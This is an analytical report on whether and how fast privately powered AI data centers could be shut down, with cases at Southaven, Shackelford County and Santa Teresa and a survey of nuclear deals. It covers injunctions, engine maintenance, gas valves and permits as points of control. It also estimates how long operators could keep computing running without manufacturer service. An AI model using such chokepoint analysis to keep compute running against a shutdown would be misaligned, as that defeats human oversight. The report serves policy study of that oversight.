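xAI shut off eleven turbines at Southaven to meet a deadline it had agreed to with a regulator. SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026) reported the shutdown on August 31, about a year after those units arrived. They had a combined capacity of 290 MW, but xAI had brought in nine others with 270 MW in July, the last two on the final day the state allowed. The site ended August with almost as much capacity as it had at the start of July, so the shutdown probably had little or no effect on xAI's computing.

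xAI has added turbine trailers faster than the courts have acted. The number of trailers rose from 27 to 69 between the NAACP's notice in February and the middle of July. The two October rulings came more than five months after the request for an injunction. They decided only that the case could go on, and neither required xAI to turn anything off.

An injunction could still work quickly once a judge grants it, because operators can shut down a gas turbine in minutes. Getting one is harder, because a judge has to weigh the harm from the pollution against the harm from stopping the plant, and also consider the public interest. xAI argued in its October brief that without the turbines Grok "would effectively cease to function", that customers of other AI companies would feel the effects too, and that it would lose billions of dollars. It also said the military "relies on Grok for targeting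 operations" in a current conflict. xAI has a strong incentive to make the damage sound severe. But if its claims are even roughly right, the site depends heavily on its own plant, and each important customer xAI adds would make it harder for a judge to stop the plant.

The NAACP's case will also become less useful for stopping the computers over time. It rests on missing permits, but the 41 permanent turbines have a permit. Under the July order, the last trailer must shut down by July 14, 2027. After that, to stop the permanent turbines, a court would have to overturn their permit or find that xAI had violated its terms.

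Mississippi could have acted much faster. Its environment department created the exemption with a letter and could have tried to withdraw it the same way, although xAI might have fought that in court. Under the July order, if xAI breaks the conditions for a turbine, that turbine immediately loses its exemption and needs a permit. Floodlight quotes a former official, Buckheit, who would have expected at least a stop-work order by January. The federal government also has emergency powers under the Clean Air Act, but it went to court to protect the plant. The turbines kept running mainly because both governments wanted them to, so the case is a poor test of whether a determined government could shut down a privately powered data center.

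## OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County: keeping hundreds of gas engines running

At Southaven, the question was whether anyone would order xAI's turbines to stop. But generators that run day and night also wear out, and their manufacturers have many of the parts and skills needed to repair them. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will run on hundreds of engines from one manufacturer, so it is a good case for working out how soon the computers would stop if that manufacturer refused to help.

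### The campus and its power plant

Vantage Data Centers is building the campus, called Stargate Frontier, for Oracle, which will run the computers for OpenAI. The plan is for ten buildings on 1,200 acres, with 1.4 GW of IT capacity. VoltaGrid, which brought the first generators to Colossus 1, will build and operate the power plant. It named the pipeline company Energy Transfer as its gas supplier (VoltaGrid, 2025). Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier* reports no public plan to connect the campus to the grid.

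On November 19, 2026, Texas gave VoltaGrid a permit for 620 gas engines totaling 2,582 MW, according to Thomas's *Texas Clears the Way* (2026). The permit replaced one for 210 engines and 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs. The state's next governor, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned on pausing data center permits but has said she has no power to stop data centers that already have permits.

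The Austrian manufacturer INNIO Jenbacher makes the site's reciprocating gas engines. VoltaGrid can install up to 250 rated at 3.22 MW and up to 370 rated at 4.80 MW, in ten groups called power blocks. It also plans 20 diesel engines of about 1.5 MW each for a black start, or starting the plant without outside electricity. A gas engine needs power for its pumps, fans and controls before it can generate any, and an off-grid site can't draw that power from a utility.

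Pandey and colleagues report that VoltaGrid pairs its engines with synchronous condensers to handle the rapid power swings of AI computing. xAI used batteries for this. Synchronous condensers are generators that spin without burning fuel. Their heavy rotors add inertia, which covers the few seconds the engines need to adjust.

Forecasts of when the campus will open differ by almost a year. Holbrook and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI would start operations there "imminently". *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, published in July by the research group Epoch AI, found no computers running and estimated that the first building would open in August 2027 and the tenth in November 2028. Epoch AI adds six months for installation and testing to the construction dates that developers file with the state. One such filing, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers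 Project Details Page* (2026), gives February 15, 2027, as the completion date for one building.

Cleanview expects the first power between late 2026 and mid-2027. It bases this on OpenAI's campus in nearby Abilene, where the first phase took 15 months from the start of construction. At that pace, Frontier would open in December 2026. But on November 20 Thomas still described the campus as under construction, so it is probably not running yet, and most of its capacity is at least a year away.

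### Why hundreds of small engines are safer than one big turbine

An off-grid plant needs its own spare machines. In the basic arrangement, called N+1, the plant can still meet its full load after one machine fails. N+1+1 adds another spare, so the plant can meet its full load even if one machine fails while another is down for maintenance.

Pandey and colleagues give the example of a data center that needs 200 MW and has 26 engines of 11 MW each. Normally 23 of them run at about 79% of full output. If one fails, the other 22 go up to about 83%, and the three idle engines are still available.

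A second version of the site has nine 30 MW aeroderivative turbines, seven of them running at about 95%. If one fails, the remaining six can make only 180 of the 200 MW the site needs. Batteries must supply the other 20 MW for the five to ten minutes it takes to start an eighth turbine, or the operators must switch off some computers. A site with a single 200 MW turbine would lose all its power if that turbine failed.

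A simple calculation shows how much the number of machines matters. Assume that every machine, whatever its size, is available 95% of the time, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The 95% is a made-up figure, though not an unreasonable one. With *n* machines, the chance that exactly *k* are out at a given moment is

C(*n*, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* machines out of *n*. Adding up the cases in which too few machines are left gives the share of the year when the plant can't supply the full 200 MW.

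| Machines | Total capacity | Time short of 200 MW per year |
|---|---|---|
| One 200 MW turbine | 200 MW | 438 hours |
| Two 200 MW turbines | 400 MW | 22 hours |
| Nine 30 MW turbines | 270 MW | 73 hours |
| Twenty-six 11 MW engines | 286 MW | 14 minutes |

The engines are by far the most reliable, at better than 99.99%, and need much less total capacity than the two big turbines. The nine smaller turbines fall short of demand more often than the two big ones, but they still supply 180 MW with three of them out, whereas a shortfall with the two big turbines leaves the site with no power at all.

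Frontier's engines are smaller still compared with its load. INNIO Group (2025) described an earlier 2.3 GW order from VoltaGrid as 92 "power packs" of 25 MW each, so losing a whole pack would remove about 1% of the plant's capacity. Pandey and colleagues estimate that the campus could need 1.4 to 1.5 times its IT capacity at peak, mostly because of cooling in the Texas heat. On that estimate, the 2.3 GW plan left 10% to 17% extra for spares. If VoltaGrid installs everything in the new permit, the spare capacity will be about 480 to 620 MW, or roughly a fifth of the plant. Its plan for the first 210 engines had much less spare capacity, with only 13 as backup, according to Construction Owners' *Oracle and OpenAI to Power New Texas Data Center Off the Grid*.

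### The outages in Virginia and Abilene

The table assumes that machines fail one at a time, but engines at the same site share a gas supply, controls and electrical equipment, and may share a design defect. Having 600 engines doesn't protect the site if something they all depend on fails.

Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* reports that in July 2026, a fault at an off-grid data center in Virginia took its gas turbines out of service for 24 hours. The site switched to diesel generators while smoke from Canadian wildfires was already polluting the air. Neighbors complained of burning lungs and noise, and a local official called for new laws on generators. Axios doesn't name the data center, but it is almost certainly Vantage's site in Sterling, the only one in Virginia among the four operating sites that Thomas counted in mid-2026. That site has eight turbines,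 but having several did not prevent the outage.

Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, citing The Information, reports that the Abilene campus had earlier gone offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment. These outages are weak evidence against off-grid power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes a mix of grid power and on-site gas at Abilene, and Crusoe didn't finish installing the turbines until January. A cooling failure can also shut down a data center even when its electricity is reliable.

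Even so, Christian Okoye, who runs the risk analysis firm Occam Edge, told Axios that power engineers doubt off-grid data centers will meet their reliability targets, and that investors have little information about the problem.

During the Virginia outage, all the turbines stopped for a day but the diesels kept the site supplied, so anyone who wanted to stop the computers by cutting their power would have had to stop the diesels too. Frontier will have much less separate backup. Cleanview reports that the Jenbacher engines are meant to provide both the main power and the backup. The black-start diesels total only about 30 MW, enough for 2% of the planned computers even if none of it went to cooling.

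### How mechanics look after a gas engine

A Jenbacher engine has 20 or 24 cylinders and may run for 8,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. A car driven for that long at 50 miles an hour would cover 400,000 miles. Mechanics therefore schedule work by running hours, and the jobs get larger as the hours add up.

1. In a minor service, mechanics stop the engine, change the oil and filters, clean or replace the spark plugs, and adjust the valves. Pandey and colleagues use 2,000 hours as an illustrative interval, which is about three months.
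2. In a top-end overhaul, they take off the cylinder heads and replace the worn valves and seals. They also inspect the cylinders and usually rebuild or exchange the turbocharger, which forces air into the engine. Holbrook and colleagues give 20,000 hours as an example from Caterpillar, or about two and a half years.
3. In a major overhaul, they take the engine apart down to the crankshaft and replace the bearings, pistons and cylinder liners. They may do this in a workshop and put a rebuilt engine in its place. Some Jenbacher engines need major work at 60,000 hours and others at 80,000, after seven and a half to ten years.

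If each of Frontier's 620 engines runs 8,000 hours a year, together they will accumulate 4.96 million engine-hours. Dividing that total by each maintenance interval gives the number of jobs due per year once the engines' ages are spread out. The figure for top-end overhauls uses an interval taken from Caterpillar.

| Job | Interval | Jobs per year at Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Minor service | 2,000 hours | 2,480 |
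| Top-end overhaul | 20,000 hours | 165 to 186, not counting those done during a major |
| Major overhaul | 60,000 to 80,000 hours | 62 to 83 |

That is nearly seven minor services a day and more than one major overhaul a week. The fleet will have almost 14,000 spark plugs. Each engine is a small part of the plant, so mechanics can do all this work without interrupting the computers, as long as they keep up with it.

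VoltaGrid will install most of the engines within a year or two of each other, so almost none will need a major overhaul before the mid-2030s, and then hundreds will need their first at about the same time. The operators can spread out the work by running some engines more than others and overhauling a few early.

### How turbines differ

A turbine has far fewer moving parts than a piston engine and needs less daily attention, but its overhauls are bigger. The blades just behind the burners spin in gas hot enough to melt ordinary steel. They slowly stretch and crack, and each start and stop adds to the damage as the metal heats and cools. Between overhauls, technicians look for this damage with a borescope, a small camera on a flexible tube.

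A large power-station turbine in steady use typically needs a combustion inspection every 8,000 to 12,000 operating hours. Mechanics open the burners and replace damaged fuel nozzles and the metal liners that hold the flame. At about 24,000 hours, they do a hot-section inspection, in which they also remove the casing around the first blades and replace or recoat the worn ones. At about 48,000 hours, they do a major inspection, which can take the turbine out of service for weeks. They open the whole machine, lift out the rotor, and check the compressor and bearings.

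Owners of aeroderivative turbines can avoid most of that wait. These turbines are based on jet engines, which airlines need to exchange quickly, so mechanics can unbolt the worn core, install a spare and send the old one to a workshop. Pandey and colleagues report that some vendors offer such swaps as a service. The generator can then be running again in days, but only if the vendor has a spare core and is willing to supply it.

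### Who has the parts and the skills

Many companies sell oil, filters and spark plugs, and a campus can store months of supplies. Most of a gas engine is ordinary cast iron, steel and aluminum. Pandey and colleagues say only the hottest parts, in the pistons, combustion chambers and turbochargers, need nickel and cobalt alloys. High-speed gas engines work much like the diesel generators that data centers have used for years, so mechanics with related experience are fairly easy to find. Cylinder heads and engine control systems are harder to replace without the manufacturer.

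VoltaGrid depends heavily on one manufacturer. Microgrid Knowledge's *Going Deeper to Speed AI Power Faster* reports that the company has agreed to buy another 300 Jenbacher engines (1.5 GW) on top of the original 2.3 GW. Standardizing makes maintenance easier, because mechanics need to know only one kind of engine and can keep a single stock of parts. By contrast, at Meta's Socrates South plant in Ohio, the developer Williams has combined three models of turbine with a fleet of piston engines, which complicates maintenance but makes a defect in one design less dangerous.

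Turbine owners depend on the four Western firms that make the blades: Precision Castparts, Howmet Aerospace, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters. They cast blades for the most demanding conditions as single crystals of nickel alloy, because ordinary metal tends to fail at the boundaries between its crystals at high temperature. A local machine shop can't do this. The blades also need small amounts of rare materials such as yttrium, whose export China controls. A government could therefore pressure turbine owners through a foundry or a mine, but this would work slowly and also affect airlines and utilities.

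Manufacturers and specialist firms usually sell long-term service contracts along with the machines. The contractor monitors temperatures, vibration and oil condition remotely, and can order parts before something breaks. Holbrook and colleagues report that the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy does most of the installation and maintenance with its own staff. This gives Bloom more influence over its customers than an engine maker has, since the stacks of cells that produce the electricity last only five or six years.

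If the remote monitoring connection carries commands as well as readings, someone could in principle use it to stop an engine quickly. But the engine can run without it, and an operator who expected a hostile command could disconnect it.

### What happens when service stops

Suppose manufacturers refused to support Frontier once the engines' ages had spread out, and VoltaGrid retired each engine when it was due for an overhaul the company couldn't do. The plant's spare capacity equals about 115 to 150 engines. If VoltaGrid could still do top-end overhauls but not major ones, it would lose 62 to 83 engines a year, and the spares would last between 17 months and two and a half years. If it could do neither, it would lose about 250 engines a year, and the spares would last six or seven months.

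Even then, the operators would at first have to switch off computers only on the hottest days. They could also run engines past their recommended hours, at a higher risk of breakdown, or take parts from some engines to repair others. A newer plant would have more time, because the first top-end overhauls at Frontier aren't due until about two and a half years after the engines start. A plant most needs the manufacturer's engineers during installation and testing, so refusing to help would do more to delay an unfinished plant than to stop a working one.

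After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Siemens Energy and General Electric pulled back from the country, and sanctions cut Russian power companies off from official parts and service for their Western gas turbines. The operators avoided a sudden wave of shutdowns by using parts they had in stock, hiring Russian repair firms, and buying or copying components they could no longer order from the makers. Most of the turbines appear to have kept running for years, although companies evading sanctions have good reason to hide which machines they have had to patch up or run less.

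Crimea provides a longer test of running turbines without the manufacturer's help. In 2017, Siemens turbines sold for use in Russia turned up in Crimea in breach of European sanctions, and Siemens refused to help install or service them. Two power plants were running on them at full capacity by March 2019, and both were still supplying the peninsula when the wider cutoff began three years later.

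Another, much faster stop, which Russia blamed on missing service, happened because a pipeline's operator was willing to stop the gas. In June 2022 Gazprom, the state gas company, cut the flow through its Nord Stream 1 pipeline to Germany by 60%, saying that a Siemens turbine used to pump the gas was stuck in Canada after an overhaul. Canada agreed to release the turbine in July, but Gazprom wouldn't take it back, and the German government called the problem a pretext.

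VoltaGrid would probably do worse than Russia without its suppliers. Russia has its own turbine industry, and a national grid that let it rest some machines and run others harder, while an off-grid campus has only its own spares. But piston engines are easier to repair than turbines, and OpenAI's revenue would pay for a lot of improvised parts. Either way, a refusal to service the engines would take months or years to reduce the computing, so it would be useless in an emergency. To stop the campus within hours, someone would have to get VoltaGrid's operators to shut down the engines, or cut off their gas.

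## Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico: a pipeline and a permit as points of control

Project Jupiter is a data center campus under construction for Oracle and OpenAI near Santa Teresa, in southern New Mexico. Its developers want to power it with a private gas-fueled plant of 2,462 MW, about twice the capacity of xAI's permanent turbines in Southaven. On November 5, Gentin (2026) reported in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* that the finished buildings still had no power. The plant had no air permit, and the pipeline that would supply its gas had no agreed route.

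### From turbines to fuel cells

The developers first planned two gas turbine plants, along with diesel generators. According to their applications, each plant would emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for a full federal review. Regulators normally add together the emissions of neighboring plants under common control. The combined total would have far exceeded the threshold, so the plan depended on the state treating the plants separately.

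Western Water's *New Mexico delays decision on data center air permits* (2026) reports that the state received more than 7,000 public comments. In March 2026 the environment secretary, James Kenney, agreed to a public hearing, according to Prokop's *NM environment officials will hold public hearing on Project Jupiter air permits* (2026). The state moved its decision from April 22 to July 21 to allow time for the hearing.

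Oracle was still defending the turbines that month. Its *Building a sustainable future in New Mexico* (2026) mentions fuel cells only as a possible addition on the way to the state's 2045 climate goals. But on April 27 the state received a new application for a plant made up entirely of Bloom Energy fuel cells. Oracle (2026) said the new design would reduce emissions and water use.

Fuel cells produce very little of the smog-forming pollution that the 250-ton limit covers, but they still turn gas into carbon dioxide. KANW's *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit* (2026) reports that the plant could emit more greenhouse gases a year than Albuquerque and Las Cruces combined. The new application also restarted the state's review period. The Environment Department declared the application complete on May 27 and had 180 days, until November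 23, to decide. The developers' redesign thus added four months to the schedule, one more than the state had added for the hearing.

### The pipeline route

The gas would arrive through a 17-mile pipeline called Green Chile. Energy Transfer plans to build it through its subsidiary Transwestern. Energy Transfer also supplies gas to VoltaGrid for OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County. Part of Green Chile's route crosses state trust land, which New Mexico manages to earn money for schools and other public institutions.

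Stephanie Garcia Richard, the elected official in charge of that land, refused the route in March and again in July. Her reasons were low revenue for the trust and harm to the environment, according to *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again* (D'Ammassa, 2026). Transwestern then delayed the pipeline's start date from August 15, 2026 to February 1, 2027, according to *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (The Next Web, 2026).

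Garcia Richard has no authority over power plants or AI, and delayed the largest private plant in this part of the report only as a landlord. The refusal may not last, because Garcia Richard's final term ends with 2026 and a successor could approve the route. Federal approval of an interstate pipeline can also let its builder take state land by court order. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, is contesting that approval too, and called the federal review "inadequate", as Bowling (2026) reports in *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review*.

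### The hearing and the Supreme Court

Max Shepherd, the hearing officer for the air permit, first scheduled the hearing for October. The developer, Yucca Growth Infrastructure, objected that this left the department too little time before November 23, and Shepherd moved the hearing up to September 14.

New Energy Economy, a clean energy group in Santa Fe, asked Shepherd to throw out the application because nobody had legally authorized the pipeline. Shepherd ordered the developer and the state to answer questions about the fuel supply, including whether the plant had a lawful alternative source. Shepherd withdrew the order a few days later, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Project Jupiter hearing officer reverses course on air quality permit application*.

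The group took the same argument to the New Mexico Supreme Court, which paused the hearing in August. On September 1 the court unanimously refused to let the proceedings partly resume, News From The States reports. On September 17 it unanimously lifted the pause and rejected the group's challenge (Salas 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). If the group had won, the land commissioner's refusal would have blocked the air permit as well as the pipeline.

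By then the hearing date had passed. On September 24, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* that, because of the energy delays, Oracle had invoked a contract clause covering events outside a company's control. Gentin (2026) reported in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* that the developers still had not started building the power plant in mid-October.

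In November the developers and the state jointly asked to postpone the hearing. The developers had not wanted more time before, and they may have wanted it now because opponents could more easily overturn a rushed decision in court. On November 9 the New Mexico Environment Department's public file contained a draft permit from July but no final permit. The department probably let the November 23 deadline pass without a decision, though that is unconfirmed.

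### How much gas a private plant needs

A gas engine that is 40% efficient needs about 8,500 Btu of fuel per kilowatt-hour. A cubic foot of natural gas contains about 1,036 Btu, so the engine burns 8.2 cubic feet per kilowatt-hour. Running 1 GW for a day produces 24 million kilowatt-hours and takes 197 million cubic feet of gas, usually rounded to 200 million. Fuel cells are more efficient and need perhaps 6,300 to 7,100 Btu per kilowatt-hour. At those rates, Jupiter would need 360 million to 405 million cubic feet a day at full output.

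Storing that much gas at the campus is impractical. A tanker truck carries about 10,000 gallons of liquefied gas, which expands to roughly 0.8 million cubic feet, so supplying Jupiter by road would take around 460 trucks a day, or one every three minutes. Diesel is much easier to store, but fuel cells can't run on it, and the April redesign dropped the diesel generators. The campus would have cleaner power than under the first plan but depend more on the pipeline.

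The pipeline holds some gas, which engineers call line pack. If the 17 miles of pipe are 24 inches across and hold gas at 800 pounds per square inch, they would contain about 18 million cubic feet, or a little over an hour's supply at full output. Pressure would fall as the plant used the gas, and the equipment needs some pressure to work, so the usable supply would probably last between half an hour and an hour. Operators could make it last longer by switching off computers.

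### From the well to the valve

Gas from a well enters small gathering lines, which take it to a processing plant. The plant removes water, which could freeze in the pipe, and heavier fuels that companies sell separately. Compressors then push the gas into a long-distance pipeline, with more compressor stations every 50 to 100 miles to keep it moving. Controllers in a distant room watch the pressure and can close many of the valves from there.

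The times below are rough estimates for a large off-grid campus without backup fuel.

| Link | Usual operator | Effect on the campus if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Wells | Oil and gas producers | Little, unless many stop at once |
| Gathering lines and processing plant | A gathering or pipeline company | Falling pressure over hours or days, unless other plants make up the loss |
| A compressor station | The long-distance pipeline company | Less gas within hours, though some may still flow |
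| The valve where the campus's branch begins | The same pipeline company | No power after about half an hour to an hour at Jupiter |
| The valve at the campus | The pipeline company or the plant's owner | No power within seconds or minutes |

In the last two rows, a pipeline company has much faster control than an engine manufacturer and doesn't need anyone at the campus to cooperate. But it needs a reason to cut off a valuable customer. Its contract normally obliges it to deliver, and a court or regulator would usually have to order it to stop.

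During a gas shortage, a plant's priority depends on its pipeline contract. A firm contract reserves space in the pipeline, and the customer pays for that space every month whether or not it uses it. An interruptible contract is cheaper but provides only whatever space is left over, so the pipeline company cuts those customers first. An AI campus that stands to lose hundreds of millions of dollars a month would be foolish to rely solely on an interruptible contract to save money. Even a firm pipeline contract doesn't guarantee a supply of gas, because customers usually buy the gas under a separate contract, and sellers can often suspend deliveries after events outside their control.

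### The Texas freeze of February 2021

In February 2021, a week of extreme cold showed how several links in this chain can fail together. Texas gas production fell from about 21.3 billion cubic feet a day just before the worst of the cold to 11.8 billion on February 17. The lost 9.5 billion cubic feet a day was enough to fuel 47 GW of gas engines.

Water and other liquids froze in wells and gathering lines, and icy roads kept crews from reaching them. ERCOT then ordered utilities to cut up to 20,000 MW of demand to prevent a complete collapse of the grid. Some of those cuts shut off power to wells, compressors and processing plants because their owners had never registered them as critical customers. Less gas reached the power stations, which made the electricity shortage worse. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for days, and more than 200 died.

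Federal investigators attributed 44% of the power station failures across the affected region to frozen equipment and 31% to fuel problems, mostly with gas. The frozen equipment was often at the power stations, where an owner can protect it with insulation and heaters. An owner can do much less about fuel problems. A campus with no grid connection could still lose power in a grid emergency if its gas came through compressors that ran on grid electricity. Texas has since required critical gas facilities to prepare for cold weather and register for protection from power cuts, so a repeat should be less severe.

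Firm contracts gave limited protection during the freeze, because many gas sellers declared that the weather excused them from delivering. The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, also issued an emergency order on who should get the remaining gas. It put homes, hospitals and other human needs first, and the power stations that served them second. A private plant that served only computers would probably have ranked lower. A government could use such an order to reduce a private plant's output within a day or so, but the order would be harder to justify when gas was plentiful.

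### A plant awaiting permission and a plant already running

New Mexico's officials could delay Jupiter without proving that it had harmed anyone, because the developers could not legally build the plant without approval from several of them. The Environment Department can refuse an air permit only on air-quality grounds, and the developers could challenge a refusal in court. But a slow decision was enough to leave finished buildings without power.

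Jupiter has no users yet, so delaying it doesn't disrupt any. At Southaven, by contrast, the NAACP has to persuade a judge to stop turbines that AI companies and their users already rely on.

Delay costs the developers money, and Bowling (2026), in *Hearing for Project Jupiter data center's air quality permit application rescheduled*, reports their claim that it would cost $325 million a month. They had an interest in giving a high figure, but it is well below the $830 million to $1 billion a month that 1 GW of AI computing could earn in rent. The same article quotes a lawyer for the opponents, who argued that a plant would be impossible to undo once built. That is too strong, since courts can close plants, but Southaven shows why opponents would rather win before construction.

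The state has the most bargaining power while the developer is still waiting for a permit, so that is the best time for officials to secure a quick way to stop the plant later. Once the plant is permitted and running, the department can inspect it, fine its owner for violations, or try to revoke the permit, but the owner can contest each step. An air permit is poorly suited to providing a quick way to stop the plant, however, because its conditions have to concern pollution. The department couldn't easily use one to require a shutdown whenever an AI model misbehaved.

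Blocking one plant also does little about AI that already exists. OpenAI has other campuses, and the delays in New Mexico did not stop any computers there. The officials were concerned with air, water and revenue from public land, and did not intend their decisions to control what the computers do.

### States that approve plants faster

Other states are shortening the period in which officials have this stronger position. Ohio, where Meta has built private gas plants, has a 45-day process for approving some of them. The Ohio Power Siting Board, which reviews the location and design of large power plants, makes the decision. Developers still need an air permit from the state's environmental agency, and a state can't waive the federal rules for the biggest polluters.

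West Virginia went further in limiting local governments' power to oppose these projects. A 2025 law lets the state certify districts where data centers run on their own microgrids, and bars counties and cities from applying their zoning and noise rules there.

These laws have a reasonable purpose, since a long review can delay even a clean plant. Jupiter's developers lost months after switching to a design with much less smog-forming pollution. States with faster reviews also attract investment that slower states lose, as xAI's choice of Southaven suggests. But a short review leaves the public less time to find problems or organize. In New Mexico, about four months passed between the turbine applications and the state's decision to hold a hearing on them.

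## Nuclear deals: Susquehanna, the Crane restart and small reactors

Closing one valve would stop Project Jupiter within about an hour. A nuclear reactor, which makes steam from the heat of splitting uranium atoms, can run for 18 to 24 months before it needs more uranium, so cutting off the fuel would not quickly stop a campus with its own reactor.

Technology companies have signed deals for about 12 GW of nuclear power since 2024. The reactors usually aren't wired directly to the companies' data centers, even though announcements usually name a reactor and a technology company together. Most of the capacities and dates below come from *Nuclear, SMR & Behind-the-Meter Power Deals for AI Data Centers* (2026), an online compilation from May.

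| Buyer and supplier | Announced | Capacity | First power | Route to the computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Talen (Susquehanna, Pennsylvania) | March 2024, revised June 2025 | Up to 1,920 MW | Already supplying | Direct for the first 300 MW, then the grid |
| Microsoft, Constellation (Crane, Pennsylvania) | September 2024 | 835 MW | 2027 | Grid |
| Meta, Constellation (Clinton, Illinois) | June 2025 | 1,121 MW | June 2027 | Grid |
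| Google, NextEra (Duane Arnold, Iowa) | October 2025 | 615 MW | Early 2029 | Grid |
| Meta, Vistra (three plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania) | January 2026 | 2,609 MW | Late 2026 | Grid |
| Google, Kairos (first plant in Tennessee) | October 2024 | Up to 500 MW | 2030 | Grid, for the first plant |
| Amazon, X-energy (Washington State) | October 2024 | 320 to 960 MW | Early 2030s | Grid |
| Meta, Oklo (Ohio) | January 2026 | Up to 1,200 MW | 2030 | Grid |
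| Meta, TerraPower (several sites) | January 2026 | Up to 2,800 MW | 2032 | Probably the grid |
| Fermi America (Texas), tenant unconfirmed | June 2025 | About 4,400 MW of nuclear | 2032 | Direct |

The first five deals use existing reactors and total 7,100 MW. Talen originally planned to supply up to 960 MW of that directly to Amazon's campus, but it had permission for only 300 MW and later planned to move even that onto the grid.

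### Amazon and Susquehanna

Susquehanna is a two-reactor plant in northeastern Pennsylvania with a capacity of about 2,476 MW. Talen Energy runs the plant and owns 90% of it. A bitcoin mine called Nautilus used to take power there. In March 2024, Talen sold Amazon a data center campus beside the plant for $650 million. According to the American Nuclear Society's *FERC denies Talen-Amazon agreement*, the campus was planned for 960 MW, and Amazon's minimum purchases would rise in steps of 120 MW.

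The plant's agreement with the grid operator allowed only 300 MW of direct supply. Talen wanted to raise that to 480 MW, but federal regulators refused in November 2024. S&P Global reported that two utilities, AEP and Exelon, had objected that the change would add $58 million to $140 million a year to other customers' grid costs. Amazon could still use the first 300 MW, and World Nuclear News' *Regulator rejects amended Susquehanna power agreement* quotes Talen saying that the first phases of the campus would go ahead on that basis.

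Talen then gave up on expanding the direct connection and wrote a different contract. POWER Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA* describes a 17-year, $18 billion agreement from June 2025 for up to 1,920 MW, with the full capacity due by 2032. The reactors send their output into the PJM grid, and the local utility, PPL, delivers electricity to Amazon. Amazon still pays Talen, which can also sell it power at other sites in Pennsylvania, something a direct connection would not allow.

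Talen planned to make the switch during a refueling shutdown in spring 2026, which the company says ran from March 23 to May 4. Whether the wiring changed on schedule is unconfirmed. On May 5, executives told investors that Amazon was filling its halls near the plant with equipment, but they didn't mention the switch (Talen Energy, *TLN Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). Good (2026) wrote in February that Talen had moved to the grid-connected model in 2025, which is when it signed the contract.

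After the change, PPL can disconnect the campus without touching the reactors. Under the old arrangement, someone would have had to open a breaker at the plant or the campus.

The direct connection still left Amazon dependent on the grid. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so pumps have to keep cooling it. US safety rules require a large conventional plant to have grid power for those pumps, with diesel generators in reserve. If both required grid connections fail, a typical license gives the operators 24 hours to restore one before they must start shutting down.

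In practice, a large reactor usually stops much sooner. When its grid connection opens, it has nowhere to send most of its output, and protective equipment shuts it down. Nine US reactors shut down automatically in the blackout of August 2003. Several Canadian reactors disconnected and kept running at reduced power, so a reactor can be designed to avoid this shutdown. But a campus wired to an ordinary US reactor would probably lose power at about the same time as its neighbors.

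### Crane, Duane Arnold and the other existing plants

Constellation is restarting Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, which it has renamed the Crane Clean Energy Center. The 1979 accident happened in Unit 2. Unit 1 closed in 2019 for economic reasons. Microsoft agreed in September 2024 to buy the restarted unit's output for 20 years.

World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reports that Constellation is ahead of schedule and expects to return 835 MW to the grid in 2027. The Energy Department has lent the company $1 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, finished its environmental review in September 2026. Constellation also asked the NRC for an exemption and three license changes, which would let the reactor run until April 2034.

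Crane will clearly sell into the grid. In June 2026, federal regulators let Constellation transfer 760 MW of grid rights from a plant in Philadelphia to Crane, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). Those rights let a power plant sell capacity to PJM, and a plant that served only a private campus would not need them.

Google's deal at Duane Arnold is much like this one. NextEra closed the Iowa plant in 2020 after a windstorm damaged its cooling towers. Google will buy most of the output for 25 years, and a local electricity cooperative will buy the rest. The third US plant due to restart, Palisades in Michigan, has contracts with rural cooperatives. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* puts the three plants' combined capacity at 2.25 GW. The Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered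 nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) calls the attempt unprecedented. *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate* (Larson, 2026) describes all three restarts as following the same federal approach.

Meta's contracts mostly cover plants that never closed. Vistra will sell it 2,176 MW from two plants in Ohio, and another 433 MW from uprates at those two and a third in Pennsylvania. In an uprate, the owner replaces equipment such as turbines, or changes how it uses the fuel, and the NRC approves a higher output. Google has a similar $4.3 billion deal with Constellation for 890 MW of uprates, according to Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates*. Patel (2026), in *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan*, reports that the federal government has conditionally offered to finance 1.1 GW of uprates at eight of Constellation's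 plants. These uprates all add generation to plants that already supply the grid.

Vistra's existing Comanche Peak plant in Texas is harder to classify. In September 2025, Vistra agreed to sell 1,200 MW, half the plant's output, but did not name the buyer.

The grid deals do almost nothing to make a campus harder to switch off, because the contracts determine who pays for the reactor but not where its electricity goes. Microsoft's data centers will keep running on power from other plants if Crane shuts down, and Crane will keep running if a grid operator disconnects one of the data centers.

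### Small reactors, and one private nuclear campus

A small modular reactor produces up to about 300 MW and is built largely in a factory. Technology companies' deals for new designs are less certain than their contracts with existing plants, because nobody has built most of these designs at commercial scale.

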